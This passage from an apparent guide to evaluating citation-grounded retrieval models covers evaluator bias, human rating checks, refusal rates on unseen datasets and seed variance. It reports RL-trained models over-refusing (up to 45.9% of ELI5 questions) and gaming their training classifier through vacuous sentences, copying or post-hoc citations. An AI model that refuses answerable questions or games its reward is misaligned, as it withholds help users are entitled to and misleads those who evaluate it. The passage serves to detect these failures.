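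Citing only the first passage gives a citation recall of 49.0, probably because the retriever tends to put the most useful passage first. A recall of 55 on this dataset would therefore be a poor result. A developer needs this baseline to know what score a model can get with no skill at choosing citations.

Citing every passage tests the evaluator as well. If some of the passages support a sentence, adding more shouldn't remove that support, so recall should stay at 84.1 or rise, but it fell to 75.6. The evaluator must have been wrong about at least 8.5% of the sentences, either when it first accepted them or when it later rejected them. Aly and colleagues found that the evaluator gives more weight to information near the start of the source text and does much worse when the evidence is in the last passage. Developers can check their own evaluator for this by shuffling the cited passages and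 scoring them again.

### A check by people

Human ratings are the only check of citation support here that doesn't depend on another model. Aly and colleagues had four raters evaluate CaLF and the model fine-tuned on four examples. The raters judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence, and whether each citation supported its sentence at least partly. Averaged over the three datasets, citation F1 was 91.5 for CaLF and 72.7 for the other model.

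Human and automatic measurements of the gain can be compared on two of the datasets. On ELI5, CaLF's lead in citation F1 was 14.0 points when people judged the citations and 15.4 when TRUE's T5 did. On ASQA, it was 28.5 and 18.9. So there is no sign that the evaluator exaggerated the improvement. People gave higher scores than the T5, partly because they gave credit for partial support when judging precision. A difference in strictness like this matters less if it stays the same after training. The raters of RLEF's summaries gave far lower scores than the classifier, but the difference was nearly the same before and after training.

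Only one person rated each answer, so there is no measure of agreement between raters, and some raters were among the paper's authors. With 30 answers from each model on each dataset, smaller differences are uncertain. For example, people rated CaLF's ELI5 answers slightly less fluent than the other model's (4.17 against 4.5 out of 5), while the automatic fluency score was slightly higher for CaLF (62.7 against 60.5). Neither difference is large enough to show which model is more fluent.

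A developer can calculate in advance how many sentences people need to label. Suppose training lowers the share of unsupported sentences from 20% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, people would have to label about 325 sentences from each model. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number, because hard questions then affect both models alike. Pham and colleagues used 250 pairs of sentences, each pair answering the same question, to confirm a drop of about eight points with ASC.

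The advice on auditing labels before training applies here too, and the raters also shouldn't know which model wrote a sentence. The developer can then use their labels to test the evaluator on each model's sentences separately. Pham and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the untrained models' sentences and 90.8% of ASC's, so training hadn't made the judge less reliable. If agreement had fallen, the automatic comparison would have been suspect even with a judge from a different model family.

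### New questions and repeated runs

A model can behave well on questions like those in its training data and badly on others. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B refused to answer before and after Pham and colleagues trained it with GRPO and a KL penalty.

| Dataset | In training? | Refusals, untrained | Refusals, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | yes | 6.1% | 14.7% |
| RAGTruth | yes | 2.7% | 7.3% |
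| ClapNQ | no | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| ELI5 | no | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| ExpertQA | no | 7.3% | 43.7% |

Refusals rise moderately on the first two datasets. The same model declines almost half the questions in ELI5 and ExpertQA but doesn't have this problem on ClapNQ, so testing on one unseen dataset may not be enough. ELI5 and ExpertQA are more revealing because their passages often fit the question poorly and the model has to write more of the answer itself. The best choice is a dataset that resembles what users will ask, preferably with weaker retrieval than the training data.

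An unseen test question should also come from a source document that wasn't used in training. Pham and colleagues made sure that no test question shared its wording or its source document with a training question. They added ExpertQA only after all training had finished, so its results couldn't influence any of their choices.

Training the same model again with a different random seed can change the result too. On ExpertQA, 8.7% of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B's authored sentences were unsupported. After three runs of ASC, the figures were 6.5%, 7.9% and 8.6%. A developer who trained once might have reported that errors fell by a quarter, or that nothing changed. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this variation, because it reflects only the choice of test questions. Two or three runs are worthwhile when the expected gain is small.

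### Which measurement reveals which failure

To use the table, the developer needs the same measurements for the untrained model. The last two rows also require the outside evidence and the removal test described in the previous section.

| Failure | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The model has learned the training classifier's errors | The training classifier's score rises much more than a held-out evaluator's or human raters' |
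| It copies more | The share of words in verbatim matches with the passages rises |
| It says less | Words and supported authored sentences per answer fall |
| It writes vacuous sentences | The classifier accepts more sentences from the question alone |
| It refuses too often | Refusals rise on questions that the passages answer |
| It answers when it should refuse | Refusals fall on questions that the passages don't answer |
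| It cites too many passages | Citation precision falls |
| It cites the wrong passage | Citation recall is low, although the full set of passages supports the sentences |
| It leaves out important facts | Coverage of the reference answer's key points falls |
| The evaluator favors early passages | Scores change when the cited passages are shuffled |
| The gain is limited to familiar questions | The gain shrinks, or refusals and copying rise, on unseen datasets |
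| The gain is a lucky run | Results differ widely between training runs |
| The answer is supported but false | A check against outside sources fails |
| The citation was attached afterward | Removing the cited passage hardly changes the sentence's probability |
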